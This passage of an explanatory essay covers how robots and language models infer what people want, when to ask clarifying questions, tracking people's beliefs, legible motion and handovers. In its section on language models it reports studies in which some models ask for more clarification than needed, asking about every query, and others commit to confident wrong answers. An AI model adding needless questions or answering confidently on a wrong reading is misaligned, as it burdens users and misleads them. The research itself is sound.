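The choice of alternatives matters even more. Suppose the engineer also lets the speaker say "the plain cup", with no more effort than anything else. Then "the cup" is a poor choice whichever cup she wants, and the robot again gives each cup a probability of 0.5. To restore the inference, the engineer has to assume that "the plain cup" takes more effort. That is reasonable, since people rarely mention that a cup has no lid, but it is another assumption about how people talk, and the formulas don't supply it.

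### When a question is worth its price

The robot could pick up the plain cup, which is more likely to be right, or it could ask. Suppose asking carries a penalty of 1 and her answer would settle the matter. If the penalty for picking the wrong cup is 10, acting without asking carries an average penalty of 0.25 × 10, or 2.5, so the robot should ask. If the penalty for the wrong cup is only 3, the average is 0.75, so the robot should pick up the plain cup. (These penalties are invented, like the others in this example.) In general, the robot should ask when the chance of a mistake multiplied by its penalty is greater than the penalty for asking. Here, that means asking when the chance of a mistake is above 10% if the penalty for the wrong cup is 10, or above 33% if it is 3.

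One mistake can be worse than the other. Suppose the woman is about to walk to the station. If she wanted the lid and gets an open cup, she spills coffee on her coat, a loss of 12. If she wanted the open cup and gets the lid, she has to take it off, a loss of 2. The average loss is 0.25 × 12, or 3, for the open cup and 0.75 × 2, or 1.5, for the lidded one. So if the robot doesn't ask, it should bring the lidded cup, even though she probably meant the open one. It should still ask if a question means a loss of 1, but not if she is on the phone and interrupting her means a loss of 2.

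A question can also be useless. If the robot asks "Do you want the cup?", the answer "yes" fits both cups, so the robot has taken a penalty of 1 for asking and still faces the original average penalty of 2.5. Asking "The one with the lid?" carries the same penalty, but the answer identifies the cup.

### Two players with one reward

So far the woman has only given her instruction and waited. In practice she can also adapt to the robot, for instance by mentioning the lid because it brought the wrong cup yesterday. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) puts the person and the robot into one model, which researchers now call an *assistance game*.

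Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot infers a person's reward function from their behaviour, has two faults. First, if the robot copied the reward function of someone who wants coffee in the morning, it would want coffee too. The engineer can fix this by giving the robot the permanent goal of maximising the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be. The second fault is harder to fix. The method assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching, but somebody who silently makes coffee at top speed is a bad teacher. A good teacher would explain the steps and show the robot where the spare coffee is. The robot might also ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or try making a cup itself.

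Formally, an assistance game has a set of possible situations, a set of actions for the human and another for the robot, and rules for how actions change the situation. It also has a reward function with settings θ that only the human knows, starting probabilities for the situation and for θ, and a discount on later rewards. The human and the robot receive the same reward at every step, so both benefit when the human teaches and the robot learns, even though neither is told to.

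Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a human makes two office supplies while a robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that assumes she is working alone as an expert would infer from two staples that θ is between 0 and 0.5, and would act on the average, 0.25. It would make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best solution to the game, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, whereas an expert working alone would do so only at exactly 0.5.

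So people who are used to a robot will deliberately behave in ways its model of an expert doesn't predict. The woman at the desk does this when she says "the one with the lid, on your left", though "the lidded cup" would be enough.

The team tested the idea with simulated people who steered a robot around a grid. The robot then had to find its own way from a random starting point. An expert went straight to the most valuable spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. An instructive demonstrator also visited the other valuable areas. Over 500 randomly chosen reward functions, robots did better on every measure after watching the instructive demonstrations. They learned best when they expected the demonstrator to be fairly reliable but not perfect, because many different preferences would lead to the same perfect route, and a robot that expects perfection can't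 tell them apart.

In an assistance game, the engineer doesn't need to write a separate rule for when the robot should ask. Asking is one more action, which carries a small penalty and changes what the robot believes, and the robot asks when the expected benefit outweighs the penalty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the robot can act optimally by tracking only the current situation and its probabilities for θ, not the full history. This makes the game much easier to solve than cooperative games in general, though it is still hard.

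The human player is the weak point, because the best solution assumes that both players settled on their strategies in advance, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that nobody can program a person this way. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) adds that the person's best strategy will usually depend on what the robot currently believes. The woman at the desk can't see that the robot gives the plain cup a probability of 0.75, so she can't judge whether it needs another word from her.

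### From ten goals to 10⁴⁰⁰

For years researchers could solve only tiny assistance games. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier work used small grids, goals such as collecting lemons or gemstones, and about ten or fewer possible reward settings. The game in *AssistanceZero* has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible reward settings. In it, an assistant has to help a person construct a building in the video game Minecraft without knowing what the finished building should look like.

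No computer could list that many goals and update the probability of each, so the assistant uses a neural network to predict what the person will do next and what she would reward. It then searches ahead through possible moves, as the game-playing program AlphaZero does in chess. People who worked with this assistant needed fewer actions of their own to finish their buildings. This is real progress in handling a large number of possible goals. But a misplaced block takes only a moment to remove, and the person's goal is a definite arrangement of blocks, whereas someone who asks for a cup has no such definite goal for how it should arrive.

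*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies how a person and an assistant can learn to work together when they can't agree on the best strategies beforehand. They interact over a series of rounds, and in each round the person has a private wish. The paper gives efficient methods for each of them to learn a near-optimal strategy without a central planner. It measures success by comparing the reward they collect with a fixed fraction of what the best pair of strategies would have earned in hindsight. The guarantee covers the total reward over many rounds, so the assistant can still make mistakes early on.

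### Words and actions together

People usually give other evidence while they speak. Suppose the woman says "the cup" with her coat on, zipping up her bag. If she does this 60% of the time when she wants the lidded cup and 10% of the time when she wants the plain one, the robot can multiply these figures by the probabilities it got from her words. The plain cup gets 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075 and the lidded cup gets 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, so the lidded cup is now twice as likely as the plain one.

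*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) presents CLIPS, a system that makes this kind of inference. CLIPS assumes that the person has a plan for herself and the robot, carries out her own part, and tells the robot some of its part. In the main example, she asks, "Can you pass me the red key?" when several keys are red. CLIPS looks for goals and plans that would explain both her movements and her request, using a language model to estimate how likely someone with a given plan would be to phrase the request that way. It then picks up the red key that fits her likely plan, whereas a system that took her words literally might have picked up either of two others.

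CLIPS chooses the action that it expects will get her to her goal with the least effort. It doesn't always need to know the goal first. If two goals require the same key, it can fetch the key and find out later which goal she has. CLIPS only approximates the solution to an assistance game, because exact solutions generally can't be computed and may require assuming that people are better strategists than they are.

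Some requests are vaguer still, and the words alone don't identify the object. *HandMeThat* (2023) is a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, for such requests. The robot has to use the state of the objects and the person's longer-term goal, which it can infer from what she has done so far. The learning programs tested in the paper did poorly, but language models have improved so much since then that those results are weak evidence about current systems. The test also takes place entirely in text. In a real kitchen, people usually point or glance at the object when they say "hand me that", which makes the request easier for a robot that can see them. The robot in HandMeThat also couldn't ask questions, because the paper left conversations of several turns for later work.

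### Setting the threshold from past mistakes

The sums about when to ask are only as good as the probabilities in them. When a language model gives the plain cup 0.75, it may be right in 90% of such cases, or in 55%. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) presents KnowNo, a method that works even if the model's confidence is badly off. It uses a statistical technique called *conformal prediction*:

1. The engineers collect N past requests for which they know the right action. For each one, a language model lists possible actions and gives each a confidence score.
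2. They write down the score that the model gave to the *right* action each time, and sort these scores from lowest to highest.
3. They choose the error rate they will accept, ε. They multiply N + 1 by ε and round down to get a whole number k. The threshold is the kth lowest score on the list.
4. For a new request, the robot keeps every option that scores at or above the threshold. If only one is left, the robot carries it out. If there are more, it asks.

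Suppose the engineers have 19 past requests, and the four lowest scores for the right action were 0.08, 0.22, 0.27 and 0.31. If they accept an error rate of 10%, k is 20 × 0.1 = 2, so the threshold is the second-lowest score, 0.22. The plain cup scores 0.75 and the lidded cup 0.25, so both stay in and the robot asks. If they accept 20%, k is 4 and the threshold is the fourth-lowest score, 0.31. Only the plain cup stays in, and the robot picks it up.

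This works because the score for a new request's right action is equally likely to fall at any place on the list. With the 19 old scores, it makes 20, so it has a 2 in 20 chance of being one of the two lowest. Only then can it fall below the threshold of 0.22, so the robot will discard the right option at most 10% of the time. The scores don't need to be accurate probabilities, since an overconfident model just gets a different threshold. The technique also keeps the set of remaining options as small as possible on average, so the robot doesn't ask people for help more than it has to.

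The guarantee holds only if the new requests resemble the old ones. A robot whose threshold was set in a quiet office may make far more mistakes in a hospital. Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only the average error rate, so a robot could stay within its 10% limit by always fetching the right cup and often fetching the wrong medicine. KnowNo counts these mistakes equally, whereas the earlier calculation weighted each mistake by how serious it was. An engineer could combine the two approaches by requiring a lower error rate for requests where a mistake would be dangerous, but would need enough past examples of such requests to set a separate threshold.

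### Do language models ask too little or too much?

Ambiguous requests are common even in written questions that were meant to be clear. In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) used a language model to find underspecified questions in several widely used tests of question answering. Depending on the test, between 16% and more than half of the questions had no single interpretation without further context. Models did significantly worse on these questions, and improved when the researchers rewrote them to be clear while keeping the same correct answers. Some wrong answers in such tests therefore come from misjudging what the question was meant to ask, rather than from a lack of knowledge.

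By default, chatbots often don't ask what an unclear instruction means. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, observe that models often commit to one interpretation and give a confident wrong answer. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it. Telling models to ask didn't solve the problem in Li and colleagues' experiments, because the models then either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

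How often a machine asks depends heavily on the model. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models office tasks with missing information on a simulated company's computer system, along with a tool for asking the user questions. Each model did 100 sessions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they asked, GPT-5.2 had already taken 43% of its steps on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had taken 50%. A question at that stage is less useful than one at the start, because the model may have to undo work. The companies that make these models have all released newer ones since, so these figures may be out of date.

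A low rate of asking isn't necessarily wrong, as the two-cups calculation showed, because the right rate depends on how bad a mistake would be and whether a sensible guess is available. *LHAW* (2026) therefore examined the questions that models asked, using a language model as the judge. The most common fault was poor quality, mainly because the models packed several questions into one. GPT-5.2 asked for more clarification than it needed in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything. Google's Gemini models were the most likely to ask for too little, in 31% of such trials. Across all the models, the judge found too little clarification in 26% of trials, but in 48% of those where the model failed the task. This doesn't prove that better questions would have prevented those failures, since harder tasks may produce both bad questions and failures. But in both studies GPT-5.2 leans towards asking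 and Gemini away from it, so it is too simple to say that language models ask too little.

Li and colleagues train a model to ask better using two rewards, one for how it asks and one for when. The first reward compares the probability that a separate, fixed model assigns to the correct answer with and without the user's reply, and equals the difference between the logarithms of the two. If "The one with the lid?" gets a reply that raises the probability of the right cup from 0.25 to 0.95, the reward is log(0.95 / 0.25), or about 1.3. If the model asks "Do you want the cup?", the reply doesn't change the probability, so the reward is zero. The second reward is positive when the model chooses correctly between asking and answering and negative when it doesn't, which stops it from asking about everything.

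The same concern affects how researchers score such systems. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a trained system that asks for clarification on 85.6% of the vague instructions in a standard test set. A system that asked about every instruction would score 100% on this measure, so *CLEAT* also reports how often the system was right about whether to ask, across both vague and clear instructions. Its score on that measure is 83.95%. Other methods with similar rates of asking differed substantially in this second score.

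A model can also do well with fewer questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a small model to question a simulated user before a programming task began, rewarding it for questions that the user could answer about things that affect the outcome. The model matched the much larger GPT-5, reaching 88% of the performance possible with complete instructions, while asking 41% fewer questions.

The model then has to use the reply. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) trained two small models to decide when to ask and found that their answers after the clarification limited their performance at least as much as their decisions about when to ask. A robot with this problem might ask which cup to pick up, hear "the lidded one", and pick up the plain cup anyway.

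Simulated users also answered the questions in *LHAW*. They are always available, and a tenth question doesn't annoy them more than the first. Studies of this kind can measure how much a question helps with the task, but not how much it bothers the person who has to answer.

### What developers tell their models

Companies that sell language models now publish long documents about how their models should interpret requests. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which Anthropic released in January 2026 and uses in training its Claude models, separates several things that a helpful answer has to respect. Three of them bear directly on unstated requirements:

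- *Immediate desires* are what the person is asking for, "interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally". Somebody who asks for a word that means happy may want several to choose from. Somebody who asks for an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed.
- *Final goals* are the reasons behind the request. A person who asks for help with one bug wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, but not necessarily fix them.
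- *Background desiderata* are standards that the answer should meet although nobody has mentioned them, such as staying in the programming language that the person is already using.

In the coffee example, the immediate desire is to hold that cup, the final goal is to drink from it, and the background desiderata include a level cup and a free handle. Anthropic notes that people might not mention such standards even if asked to explain their final goals. This limits what a machine can learn by asking. She could usefully answer "Which cup?", but if asked "How would you like me to hand it over?", she probably wouldn't think to say that the cup should be level.

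Anthropic also wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and to consider their long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic. These aims can conflict, for example when someone asks for a third cup of coffee in the evening. Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation, avoid inventing theories about what somebody "really" wants, and ask in cases of "genuine ambiguity". Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always live up to the document, which it wrote for its general-purpose models, not for robots.

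OpenAI revised its own guidance, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026 and organised it around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the change was made because models now take more consequential actions, so they need to understand people's intentions and values in situations their instructions don't address. A new subsection, "consider context carefully", covers how a model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people intend and prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A robot with such memories could learn that this woman always takes a lid on Fridays, when she leaves early.

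In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator thezvi compares the new text with the old and welcomes the longer discussion of following both the letter and the spirit of an instruction. When a request is ambiguous, the model should cover every possible meaning if it can, which for the robot would mean bringing both cups. It should check when the person might not endorse her own request on reflection, and otherwise ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative when needed. He thinks many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. He also regrets that OpenAI now lets users override the principle about controlling and communicating side effects, which used to rank higher.

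Models don't always behave as their written guidance describes. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec and said it is exploring new ways to train them. The version from a year earlier, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), came with a similar warning about the models of that time.

Even a model that followed the guidance perfectly would have to decide what counts as genuine ambiguity. Anthropic prefers this, since it generally favours judgement over strict rules, which it thinks often fail in situations nobody foresaw. With the plain cup at 0.75, whether the model should ask or act depends on how much the wrong cup would matter to her, which the model also has to estimate.

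## How can a robot allow for what the person believes, including about the robot?

A woman may make clear to a robot which cup of coffee she wants but wrongly think the coffee has cooled, and she could burn her mouth if the robot ignores that belief. She also has beliefs about the robot, such as which cup it is reaching for and when it will let go. If the robot ignores these beliefs, she may grab the cup too early or wonder what it is doing.

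### Two models of the same desk

To notice that she is wrong about something, a robot needs one model of what it believes and another of what it thinks she believes. Breazeal, Gray and Berlin (2009), in *An Embodied Cognition Approach to Mindreading Skills for Socially Intelligent Robots*, built both into a humanlike robot called Leonardo:

1. Leonardo groups what its sensors detect into objects and keeps a history of each one.
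2. It works out where the person is and which way she is facing. It sets aside anything outside a cone in front of her or hidden behind an obstacle.
3. It converts the rest to her point of view and feeds it into a second copy of the same tracking program. This copy holds its estimate of her beliefs.
4. It compares the two copies. Any difference is something she has missed or got wrong.

If somebody moves the person's cup while she is out, Leonardo's second copy receives no new data, so it keeps the cup where she last saw it. A simpler robot that only labeled each object as visible to her or not would have no record of what she remembers.

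That is enough for Maxi's chocolate, but not for the cup that a colleague refilled during the woman's meeting, because she expects coffee to cool while she is away. The robot's model of her beliefs has to let the coffee cool too. Suppose the coffee was at 85°C when she left, the room is at 20°C, and 45 minutes of cooling divides the gap by e. After an hour, the original coffee would be at 20 + 65 × e^(−60/45), or about 37°C. She won't do this sum, but she knows roughly how coffee cools. The robot can now compare her lukewarm coffee with the real coffee at 80°C. (All the figures in this section's coffee examples are invented.)

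### Cookies, chips and locked boxes

Breazeal and colleagues tested Leonardo on a version of the false-belief test in which the observer has to help instead of answering a question. The helper and a partner watch an experimenter lock cookies in one box and chips in another. The partner leaves, and the experimenter swaps the snacks. The partner then returns and tries to open one of the boxes. The helper has a packet of each snack and can hand over one. If the partner is trying to open the box that used to hold the cookies, the helper should hand over the cookies, even though that box now contains chips.

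Twenty people did these tasks without speaking. Leonardo couldn't pick up the packets, so in one version it had a remote control that opened small boxes of snacks near the partner, and in the other it could only point.

| Situation | People who gave the right snack | People who gave the wrong snack | What Leonardo did when it could only point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody swapped the snacks | 16 | 2 | Nothing, as the partner had the right box |
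| The partner missed the swap | 14 | 3 | Pointed to the right box |
| The partner missed the swap and went to a third box for a key | 13 | 0 | Pointed to the key that she really needed |
| Two partners: helping the one who missed the swap | 14 | 0 | Pointed to the right box |
| Two partners: helping the one who saw it | 13 | 4 | Nothing, as the partner had the right box |

Most of the other people gestured or did nothing. Leonardo used the remote control to open the right box in every task. This doesn't mean it understood beliefs better than people did. Several participants said they had trouble remembering where everything was, which is easy for a computer. Leonardo also had ten motion-capture cameras, and the people wore gloves and headbands with reflective markers, so it hardly had to work out for itself who was looking at what.

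The second model also helps a robot learn from demonstrations. In another experiment, a teacher put pegs into the holes of some blocks but left a blue block empty because a barrier hid it from her. A simulated Leonardo learned to fill every hole when it took her view into account, but learned to skip the blue block when that ability was switched off. Similarly, if the woman cleared all the cups from her desk except a blue one hidden behind the monitor, a household robot could wrongly conclude that she wanted blue cups left alone.

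### Tell her, do something, or leave it

Once the robot has found a false belief, it can compare the average penalties of its options, as it did when deciding whether to ask a question. Suppose the penalty is 20 for a burned mouth, 1 for a spoken warning, and 3 for holding the cup back until the coffee cools. The robot uses the 63% probability from the first calculation with Bayes' rule that she thinks the coffee has cooled, and assumes that she will burn herself if she thinks so.

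| | She may think it has cooled (63%) | She has just poured it herself (3%) | 63%, but half of all warnings come too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it | 12.6 | **0.6** | 12.6 |
| Tell her | **1** | 1 | 7.3 |
| Hold the cup back | 3 | 3 | **3** |

Many false beliefs aren't worth mentioning. If a person thinks her colleague's cup is empty when it is half full, the mistake has no effect unless she picks up the cup.

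*Proactive Robotic Assistance via Theory of Mind* treats the choice between telling and acting as a planning problem for Pepper, a partly humanlike robot. In its main example, Alice puts a bowl in one cabinet and leaves the kitchen, and Bob moves the bowl to a second cabinet. When Alice returns and takes out a can of soup, Pepper infers that she is making soup, since fetching the can would be a wasted step if she were making coffee. It works out that she probably plans to open the first cabinet, but that opening the second would work. Then it looks for an action that would make Alice and itself agree about which plans work. It can tell her where the bowl is, or make her belief true again by moving the bowl back.

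Agreement alone isn't enough, though. Pepper could tell Alice that the bowl isn't in the first cabinet and then move it somewhere else. They would agree that both plans fail, and Alice would still have no bowl. The researchers therefore also required Pepper and Alice to agree on at least one plan that works.

People watched videos of the robot Pepper in three scenes. In one, Pepper shuts a door so that a woman outside won't overhear a secret about her own birthday party. In every scene, viewers rated this version of Pepper as more helpful, and better at recognising and predicting what people think, than other viewers rated a comparison version. The researchers labelled the comparison version "ToM-Def", presumably for "deficient". Judging by the published test statistics, there were 80 viewers, and a random viewer of the first version would give a higher helpfulness rating than a random viewer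 of the comparison version 78% to 86% of the time, depending on the scene. But the researchers had scripted Pepper's arm movements and closed the door themselves, so the ratings apply to Pepper's choice of action, not its skill in carrying it out.

Pepper also had false beliefs in some of the simulations, and could send a person to the wrong room and make the job take longer. The robot should consider how sure it is that the coffee is hot before it corrects the woman at the desk.

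Another group tested what people make of such corrections. Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues (2025), in *Robot, Did You Read My Mind?*, had 110 people work online with a simulated robot that was tidying away a ball and a teddy bear. Each person chose which toy it should fetch first. Fog then covered the room and the toys changed places, so the toy was no longer where the person thought. Each participant saw one of four versions of the robot:

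- One considered both the person's beliefs and her wishes. It said that somebody seemed to have moved the toys, and asked whether to take this one or go to the other place.
- One considered only her beliefs. It mentioned the swap and picked up the toy in front of it.
- One considered only her wishes. It went where she had sent it and said it was picking up the object she had suggested.
- One considered neither. It went to the other place and said it was picking up the object.

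People found the two robots that mentioned the swap easier to understand and predict than the two that didn't. The robot that considered both beliefs and wishes also scored higher than the two that didn't mention the swap on a combined measure of how well it seemed to read the person's mind, but it didn't differ significantly from the robot that considered only beliefs. People trusted the beliefs-only robot most, though its lead was significant only over the robot that considered neither beliefs nor wishes.

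These results fit the idea that people value a robot that tracks their beliefs, but people may simply have preferred the robots that told them something useful. Only two of the robots did, and the wishes-only robot told them something misleading because it was holding the wrong toy. A robot with no model of anybody's beliefs could have earned the same ratings by following the rule "report any toy that isn't where it used to be".

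In one test case, the robot's model also drew a conclusion without enough evidence. When the person heard about the swap and told the robot to take the toy in front of it anyway, the model inferred that she still had the false belief. But she might have believed the robot and not cared which toy went first.

A robot's own actions can give a person false beliefs. If it washes the woman's cup while she is out and puts it on a different shelf, she will look in the wrong place. Favier, Shekhar and Alami (2023) extended a task planner so that the robot anticipates such beliefs before it acts. It could then wait until she is back, or put the cup where she expects it.

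### What she thinks the robot thinks

The woman's beliefs about the robot affect what she infers from a warning or from silence. Suppose she thinks the coffee is equally likely to be hot or cool, and she knows that the robot warns her about hot coffee nine times out of ten and never about cool coffee. If it hands her the cup in silence, her estimate of the probability that the coffee is hot falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5), or about 9%, and she takes a large mouthful. If the robot never warned anybody, her estimate would stay at 50% and she would take a sip first. So a robot that usually gives warnings has to give them reliably, and to know this it needs a model of what she thinks it knows.

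Each added level of beliefs about beliefs gives the robot more to track. Suppose it tracks three people and twenty facts about the desk. There are 60 possible beliefs of the form "Ann thinks the coffee is hot", 120 of the form "Ann thinks Bob thinks the coffee is hot", and 240 at the next level. With ten people, the figures are 200, 1,800 and 16,200. These counts leave out people's beliefs about their own beliefs.

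*Proactive Robotic Assistance via Theory of Mind* uses a planner that turns nested beliefs into a list of ordinary facts, and the list grows exponentially with the depth of nesting. In small household scenes, Pepper needed under 1.5 seconds to recognise a person's plan and under 2.5 seconds to find a way to resolve the disagreement. In larger delivery problems, the second step sometimes took five minutes. The researchers expect most useful cases to need little nesting. That seems right for the coffee example, where the robot rarely needs more than what she thinks and what she thinks it knows.

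### Which cup is it reaching for?

People also form expectations about a robot from the way it moves. Robohub's *Planning robot motions that humans can relate to* (2014) summarises work by Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa, who distinguish two qualities of a movement:

- A *predictable* movement is the one an observer expects when she knows the goal. It has the highest P(path | goal).
- A *legible* movement lets an observer who doesn't know the goal work it out early. It has a high P(goal | path so far).

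Robohub uses handwriting to compare predictability and legibility. A person's private diary notes are predictable because they look like her usual notes, but she writes more legibly in a letter to a friend.

A robot that moves as expected can still leave its goal unclear, as when it reaches for one of two cups standing close together. Suppose the cups are 20 centimetres apart, the gripper starts 60 centimetres back from the midpoint between them, and the robot's goal is the cup on the right. A woman watching expects the robot to prefer short paths, so for her each extra centimetre multiplies a path's probability by e^(−0.3), or about 0.74.

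If the gripper heads straight for the right-hand cup, halfway there it is only 5 centimetres to the right of the middle. It could still switch to the left-hand cup with a total path only 3.1 centimetres longer than the shortest path there. That gives the left-hand cup a weight of 0.39, compared with 1 for the right-hand cup, whose probability is therefore 1 / 1.39, or 0.72. If the gripper first swings out to 15 centimetres right of the middle, the left-hand cup becomes a much less sensible goal.

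| | Straight reach | Reach that swings out to the right |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the path | 61 cm | 64 cm |
| Probability of the right-hand cup, judged halfway | 0.72 | **0.93** |
| Likelihood of the path if she knows the goal, relative to the straight one | **1** | 0.39 |

The swing makes the goal clearer, but it is 5% longer and looks odd to somebody who already knows the goal. If it went much further out, the person watching might think the robot was reaching for the sugar. When the cups are 60 centimetres apart, a straight reach already gives the right-hand cup a probability above 0.99, so the robot has no reason to exaggerate.

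The better movement therefore depends on what she knows. If she said "the lidded cup, on your right", the robot should reach straight for it. If she said only "the cup", and the robot is 75% sure which one she meant, a legible reach shows her the robot's guess early enough for her to say "no, the other one". This adds a fraction of a second, which is often less time than a spoken question would take.

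### Doing what she expects, or explaining why not

A person can sometimes see what a robot is doing but not why. Suppose she says "hand me that" about a cup of coffee, and the robot puts it on the desk instead because the coffee is scalding and the cup has no handle or sleeve. If she doesn't know the cup is too hot to hold, the robot will seem to have disobeyed her.

Researchers including Tathagata Chakraborti and Subbarao Kambhampati distinguish the robot's own model of the task from the model a person uses to judge the robot, which may leave out things the robot knows. The best choice in the robot's model can therefore look foolish to the person. The robot can then choose something that looks sensible in the person's model, even if it is worse in its own, or it can keep its choice and explain it. The researchers call the second option *model reconciliation*. The robot looks for the smallest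 set of facts that would make its choice the best one in the person's model too.

She may not know that the cup is scalding, that the robot's battery is at 40%, or that its left gripper is slow. Telling her all of this would make her model match the robot's, but only the heat is a reason to put the cup on the desk. So the robot says, "It's too hot to hold." The explanation is honest because it uses facts from the robot's own model, provided that the designer doesn't let the robot add convenient facts from outside it.

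The robot can choose between the two options by comparing scores again. Suppose putting the cup on the desk scores 6 in the robot's model, and explaining this takes off 1, leaving 5. Wrapping the cup in a napkin and handing it to her looks normal and needs no explanation, but it takes longer and scores 3, so the robot should use the desk and explain. If she is on the phone and interrupting her to explain takes off 4 instead of 1, the desk scores only 2, and the robot should fetch a napkin.

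To make this calculation, the robot must know what she thinks it can do, which is harder to observe than what she has seen on her desk. Someone who has just met the robot may expect far too much of it, or assume it will drop whatever it picks up.

### When to take the cup

In a handover, the woman has to judge from the robot's movements whether it is offering her the cup and when she can take it. Cakmak, Srinivasa and colleagues (*Using Spatial and Temporal Contrast for Fluent Robot-Human Hand-overs*, 2011) first saw people misjudge this at a public demonstration. HERB, the two-armed robot from the earlier handover experiments, picked up a drink, turned towards a visitor with the bottle already held out, and said "Please take the drink". Newcomers took a drink 29 times. In 15 of those handovers they tried to take it too early, in 7 a demonstrator had to prompt them, and only 7 went smoothly.

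The researchers proposed two remedies. *Spatial contrast* means offering the object in a pose that looks unlike any the robot might use to do something else with it. *Temporal contrast* means carrying the object in a clearly different pose and changing to the offering pose only when the robot is ready to let go. To find a distinct pose, they showed 50 people pictures of a simulated robot with a drink and asked what it was doing. An outstretched arm suggested a handover most strongly, followed by a grip that left the front of the drink free. Tilting the drink towards the receiver helped least.

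Twenty-four people then took bottles from HERB with each combination of the two contrasts. Half watched the robot, and the other half did a task on a computer. Temporal contrast significantly reduced how long people held the bottle before HERB released it. When HERB drove up with its arm already stretched out, nine people tried to take the bottle too early. Three did so when the arm stayed only partly extended throughout. Nobody did when HERB carried the bottle close to its body and then held it out.

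Spatial contrast had no significant effect on how long HERB waited. The researchers point out that it had little chance to help, since everybody knew that HERB was there to deliver drinks. It may have signaled the offer too well, because people read the outstretched arm as an offer even while the robot was still driving. One participant preferred HERB to stop farther away before moving its arm, because when it came closer she worried that it would drive into her or hit her.

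A robot can also use the moment of release to draw attention to something else. In *Deliberate Delays During Robot-to-Human Handovers Improve Compliance With Gaze Communication*, Admoni, Dragan and colleagues (2014) wanted HERB to turn its head and look at the place where people should put an object. In early attempts, people stared at its hand and missed the signal. So the researchers had HERB hold the object for about a second longer, until its head had finished turning. Two people usually complete the transfer in about half a second, so this was a long delay.

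Thirty-two people took coloured blocks from HERB and sorted them into a yellow box and a blue box. Some blocks were both colours, and for these HERB suggested a box by looking at the one people were less likely to choose. With the delay, people looked at HERB's head more, noticed the suggestion more often and followed it more often. Even among people who noticed the suggestion, the delay made them more likely to follow it, so extra attention can't be the whole explanation. Whether HERB looked at people's faces first did not affect how often they complied.

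The delay works because people expect the giver to let go, and when that doesn't happen they look up to see why. They lose only a second if the object is a wooden block, but someone who pulls on a full cup of coffee while the gripper is closed may spill it. The robot would do better to signal before the person takes hold of the cup.

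## Do language models have a theory of mind?

The robots Leonardo and Pepper could track a person's beliefs because engineers gave them somewhere to record those beliefs. Nobody builds such a record into a language model, but much of the text it learns to predict is about people who are mistaken, and a program that could track what those people wrongly believe would predict the text better. Since 2023, researchers have disagreed about whether language models learn to do this or only learn how such stories usually go. Newer models have replaced the ones tested before 2025, so those results are now historical, but they established what researchers disagree about.

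### Popcorn in a chocolate bag

Michal Kosinski started the argument with 40 false-belief stories. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a research assistant who didn't know his hypothesis wrote them from scratch so that models couldn't have memorised the answers. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) explains that half were about objects that somebody moves, like Maxi's chocolate, and half about containers with misleading labels.

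Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, quotes one of Kosinski's stories about labels, in which Sam finds a bag of popcorn with "chocolate" written on it. Kosinski gave a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family unfinished sentences about the story and measured the probability of each next word. For a sentence about what was really in the bag, the model gave "popcorn" a probability of 100%. After "She believes that the bag is full of", it gave "chocolate" 99%. For a sentence about Sam's delight at finding the bag, it gave "chocolate" 82% and "popcorn" 14%. The model's answers about Sam therefore differed from its answers about the bag, as they should.

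*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes how Kosinski tested 11 models and compared them with children in earlier studies. Later surveys disagree about how well the models did. *Understanding Large Language Models* puts GPT-4 level with six-year-olds, while *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) gives the older GPT-3.5 a score of 93% and puts it level with nine-year-olds. GPT-3.5 is very unlikely to have outperformed its successor, so the two figures probably come from different versions of the study, which Kosinski circulated in 2023 and published in a journal in 2024.

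Ullman then changed the stories in small ways that should have changed the answers. In one version the bag is transparent, so Sam can see the popcorn and the label shouldn't fool her. The model that had passed the original stories failed on changes like this. Such changes reveal when a system has only learned that the person in these stories is wrong, as does the version in which Maxi's mother leaves the chocolate where it is.

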